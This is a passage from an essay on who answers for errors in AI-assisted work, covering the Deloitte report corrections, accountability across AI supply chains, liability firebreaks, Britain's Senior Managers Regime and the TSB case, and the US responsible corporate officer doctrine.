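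This falls short of the matching premise. Deloitte may have worked out internally who failed, but the client knows only that somebody skipped something and that the firm dealt with it.

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the whole report, and the firm sent a corrected version in September 2025 while maintaining that the errors had not affected its findings. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the department replaced this version too, in February 2026, to make further corrections, so the chief risk officer's review had apparently also missed some errors.

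*WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar dispute. In October 2026, Western Australia was seeking a refund from Deloitte for a report on universities. The report contained fake references and wrong sums. Deloitte produces many reports, so another bad one doesn't prove that the earlier discipline had no effect.

### Chains that run through several companies

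The reading list went through two companies before it reached readers. AI systems often involve many more companies, and each usually knows the firms it deals with directly but knows little about the others. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of what a company can foresee its "accountability horizon".

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, risks are hard to manage because developers can't foresee every use of their models, and the companies that use them are closest to the harm but often can't change the design. A bank that builds someone else's facial recognition into its app may learn of a bias only when customers complain, and even then may not know which supplier's system caused it. Large suppliers also tend to offer standard contracts that disclaim responsibility, which smaller customers have to accept.

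Better information about the supply chain would help up to a point. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. An investigator could use such a map to find which companies to question, but it leaves out private deals and can't show whether any of them was careless.

People inside these companies may also see the missing task as somebody else's job. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*. Many did not think it was their job to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines, or that they had the power to act on them. Some thought this work belonged to people earlier or later in the chain. Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but they show how it can arise without bad intentions.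 Engineers build modules that other people can use without knowing what is inside, so it is natural for them to think their responsibility ends with the module.

Reed and colleagues describe a version of the warehouse error at the level of companies, in which choices that were each reasonable alone combine to cause a failure. Their criteria for assigning responsibility (contribution, knowledge, control and the ability to prevent harm) are sensible, but different criteria can point to different companies.

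Suppose the consulting firm's AI agent buys the manufacturer's growth figure from a data company. The data company's agent pays a scanning company to read the accounts, and the scanning company's software reads 4 percent as 14. The scanning company introduced the error and knows how often its software misreads numbers. The data company chose the scanning company. The consulting firm decided to use the figure in a report and could have prevented the loss by checking it against the accounts. A court could weigh all of this after the client had lost $900,000, but the three companies would have little idea beforehand what they might owe.

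### Liability firebreaks

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes deciding in advance who answers for an error. It starts from an ordinary chain of contracts, in which a consulting firm hires a data company, which hires a scanning company. If the scanning company makes a mistake, the consulting firm claims against the data company, which then claims against the scanning company. Neither the data company nor the scanning company can escape responsibility for its task by blaming a subcontractor.

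This works only if the contracts are good enough. If the data company's terms limit its liability to the $50 it charged for the figure, the consulting firm can recover only $50, however badly the scanning company performed. The firm has no contract with the scanning company and may never have heard of it. As chains get longer, the person who gave the original instruction also can't realistically audit everyone further along.

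A *liability firebreak* is a set point in the chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. If there is a firebreak at the data company, the company can guarantee the growth figure, so that it owes the consulting firm the whole loss if the figure is wrong, even if the scanning company made the mistake. Otherwise it must return the task to the analyst with a note such as "Read from a scan by an outside service, not checked against the original."

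The data company's choice depends on how reliable the scan is. If one scanned figure in 10,000 is wrong in a way that would cost $900,000, the guarantee has an expected cost of

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \$900{,}000 = \$90.$$

The data company could add that to its price. If one figure in 100 is wrong, the expected cost is $9,000, and having the analyst open the accounts would be much cheaper. Either way, somebody has to think about the scanning company's error rate before the figure goes into a report.

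Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment, than for drafting an email. They also want an unalterable record of who delegated what to whom.

The proposal has some gaps. Tomašev and colleagues write of an *agent* accepting liability, but an AI agent can't do that, so a company or an insurer would have to back the promise. A small data company with $100,000 couldn't honour a $900,000 guarantee. Returning the decision to a human helps only if that person has the time and information to make it, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests will start approving them without much thought. They also haven't tested whether companies would agree to such terms. Large suppliers that now disclaim nearly all liability would have to be paid, or forced, to change.

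Still, a firebreak would have helped the *Sun-Times*. King Features would have had to either guarantee the supplement, which would have given it a good reason to edit the book list, or tell the newspaper that nobody had checked it.

### One senior manager for each area

A firebreak makes one company answer for everything beyond a certain point. An organisation can do something similar internally by naming one person to answer for a whole process, including tasks that nobody thought to assign. Slaw recommends that organisations name an owner for AI risk.

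The best-known system of this kind is Britain's Senior Managers Regime. It has applied to banks since March 2016, and the government later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission had found that top bankers avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

Under the regime, each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*, which lists what that person is in charge of. The firm sends it to the regulators when it asks them to approve the appointment. A bank must also keep a *responsibilities map*, which shows how the statements fit together and who reports to whom. Every area of the bank's business must have a senior manager with overall responsibility for it, so anyone who reads the map can look for gaps before they cause harm.

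If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can take action against the senior manager in charge of that area. They have to prove that the manager didn't take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this requirement before it was used.

A senior manager can delegate work but must choose a suitable person and supervise them properly. This duty is separate from the duties of the people they manage, as Lenden Webb's duty to supervise was in *Hill v. Workday*, so making one person responsible for the whole adds a duty without reducing anyone else's.

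The regime doesn't cover consulting firms, but the department head in the example could have a similar statement covering all AI-assisted client reports. After the warehouse error, the question would be whether the head had taken reasonable steps to check the list of jobs for gaps. Asking an accountant to read the list would probably have been enough.

### The TSB case

The British bank TSB once belonged to Lloyds, and it still used Lloyds' computer systems after the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. TSB hired Sabis, Sabadell's technology company, to build and run a replacement, and Sabis depended on many subcontractors. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to the new system. The data arrived safely, but the system failed. Many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and the bank didn't return to normal until December.

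Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022, and the bank paid £32.7 million in compensation. In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after a 30 percent discount for settling.

The regulator's case against Abarca concerned how he had supervised Sabis. He hadn't written the software or run the data centres himself. Before the move, Sabis had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but parts of that confirmation described what it expected to happen rather than checks it had completed. The regulator found that Abarca should have made sure that TSB got better assurance and reassessed Sabis's ability to do the work during the project.

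So a senior manager may rely on a supplier, but has to find out what the supplier's confidence is based on. An executive who buys an AI system is in much the same position. If the vendor promises that its system "doesn't make up figures", the executive should ask how the vendor tested this, on what kind of documents, and whether the model has changed since. Webb had accepted such a promise from a salesperson.

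The case supports the full-consequence premise, since Abarca was fined for his own failure, and his fine was not set as a percentage of the bank's fine. It was less than 0.2% of TSB's and came five years after the failure.

### Did the regime change how people behave?

Fines like Abarca's are rare. The regime was seven years old when the regulator fined him. In the best-known earlier case, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. They fined Staley for something he did himself, so his case is weak evidence of how the regime treats a manager who fails to supervise.

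Such rare fines may still deter executives, because a published finding can also damage or end a career. If one failing manager in 50 received a fine like Abarca's, the expected fine for failing would be £81,620 ÷ 50, or about £1,600, which is very little for a bank executive. But most executives would give up far more than that to avoid a published finding. We would see few cases if the regime worked very well, but also if regulators found the cases too hard to prove, so we can't conclude much from the low number.

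In the Prudential Regulation Authority's December 2020 evaluation, a large majority of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved behaviour. This is mildly encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator, and there was no comparison group of similar banks without the regime. Banks also changed in many other ways after the crisis. There is better evidence that managers now know what they are responsible for than that they prevent more failures.

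The regime also takes a lot of paperwork. In July 2025, the British government and its regulators proposed simplifying it, aiming to halve the burden on firms. They kept the principle of naming individuals.

### British regulators on AI

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report on AI in financial services. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need before they can rely on AI. Managers currently have to guess what "reasonable steps" means for a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

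Reed and colleagues report that the FCA's Mills Review, also from 2026, warned of a "potential gap" between what AI systems decide and the regulator's ability to identify who is responsible. Earlier FCA publications had suggested that a firm couldn't defend itself by arguing that its AI had acted autonomously, but the Mills Review left the question to future liability reform.

Reed and colleagues think the FCA's rules are less strict in practice than they look. The rules require firms to achieve certain outcomes, but regulators tend to be lenient with firms that followed their guidance, and a severe penalty for one failure in a well-run system is hard to justify. In effect, the requirement is closer to a duty of diligence. That seems fair to the named manager, who shouldn't be punished for an unforeseeable error, but it means some customers will suffer losses for which no manager is to blame.

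Britain can also regulate suppliers directly. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. A designated company has to assess itself every year, run tests and take part in incident-response exercises. The regime could eventually cover the largest AI companies, though not the small data company in the earlier example. Regulators could then question people other than a bank's senior manager about a major supplier.

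### The American version for food and drugs

American law has a harsher way of holding one person responsible. Under the *responsible corporate officer doctrine*, which courts developed mainly in food and drug cases, an executive can be guilty of a crime without having taken part in the violation or known about it.

The doctrine goes back to *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority thought it better to put the risk on people who could at least inform themselves than on a public that could not protect itself.

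In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied this to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 16 warehouses. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse the next year, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about Baltimore. Park consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the vice president in Baltimore was taking corrective action. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, they found improvements but also more signs of rodents.

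Park argued that he had to rely on subordinates and couldn't have done anything more useful. The Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. He could have defended himself with evidence that he was powerless to prevent it, but after the trouble in Philadelphia he was already on notice that the people he relied on weren't keeping the warehouses clean.

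| | Senior Managers Regime | Responsible corporate officer doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | British financial firms | Mainly American food, drug and medical-device companies |
| How the law picks the person | By a statement written in advance | By the authority the person held at the time |
| What the authorities must prove | A breach in the manager's area, and a lack of reasonable steps | A violation that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct |
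| Main defence | "I took reasonable steps" | "I was powerless to prevent it" |
| Possible penalties | A fine, a public censure or a ban | A criminal conviction, with a fine or prison |

Penalties can be much heavier than Park's. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives over a salmonella outbreak.

The doctrine could matter for AI because it is part of the same body of law that the Food and Drug Administration enforces against companies like Purolea Cosmetics Lab. If an executive let an AI agent write the manufacturing procedures, showing that the agent had never mentioned a rule would not help the executive's defense, because the crime does not require knowledge of the violation.

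That certainty makes the doctrine a strong threat, but it can also punish people who did nearly everything right. The British test of reasonable steps is fairer to the individual but harder to enforce. Under the British test, people also know in advance that the duty is theirs, whereas Dotterweich and Park could have first learned this when they were prosecuted.

### Can one person know enough?

The most serious objection to naming one person is that nobody can know everything that happens in a large process. Management researchers use the term *span of control* for the number of people one manager can supervise effectively, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that there must be a similar limit for AI agents. A department head whose staff produce 4,000 AI-assisted reports a year can't read them all, and so couldn't honestly accept the job if it meant guaranteeing every figure.

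But the head can answer for the process. To look for missing jobs, the head could take the last 20 errors that clients complained about and ask whose job it was to catch each one. If catching six of them was nobody's job, the list of jobs is incomplete. This check takes an afternoon and would reveal the gap in the warehouse case as soon as one client had complained about a similar error, but it would miss any gap that hasn't yet caused a complaint.

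Another objection is that people who fear personal blame will spend their time preparing a defence. A senior manager might demand a signed assurance from every subordinate and supplier, read none of them, and keep them in case of an investigation. Abarca's case offers some protection against this, because the regulator considered how reliable the supplier's assurance was, not just whether he had one. Reed and colleagues describe the opposite temptation, to know as little as possible, because better monitoring produces better evidence against the firm. A regulator can counter this by treating a failure to look as a failure to take reasonable steps, and by going easier on managers who report problems themselves.

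The named person can also become a moral crumple zone. If the firm appoints a "head of AI accountability" who can't change deadlines, hire reviewers or stop a report, it can dismiss this person after a scandal and carry on as before. The *Park* defence suggests testing whether the person had the power to prevent the harm. Bell would have passed this test because she could have ended the supplements or sent them to an editor, but a compliance officer who could only write memos about them would not.

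Deloitte had a partner in charge of the Australian report. Naming someone internally didn't prevent the errors or tell the client who had failed and what consequences they faced. In the TSB case, a regulator outside the bank investigated, published its reasons and named the person it fined. Consulting firms have no such regulator for most of their work, but a client can get some of the same accountability by contract. The contract can require a named partner with the authority to hold back the report, and a written account of any failure that says who was supposed to catch it.
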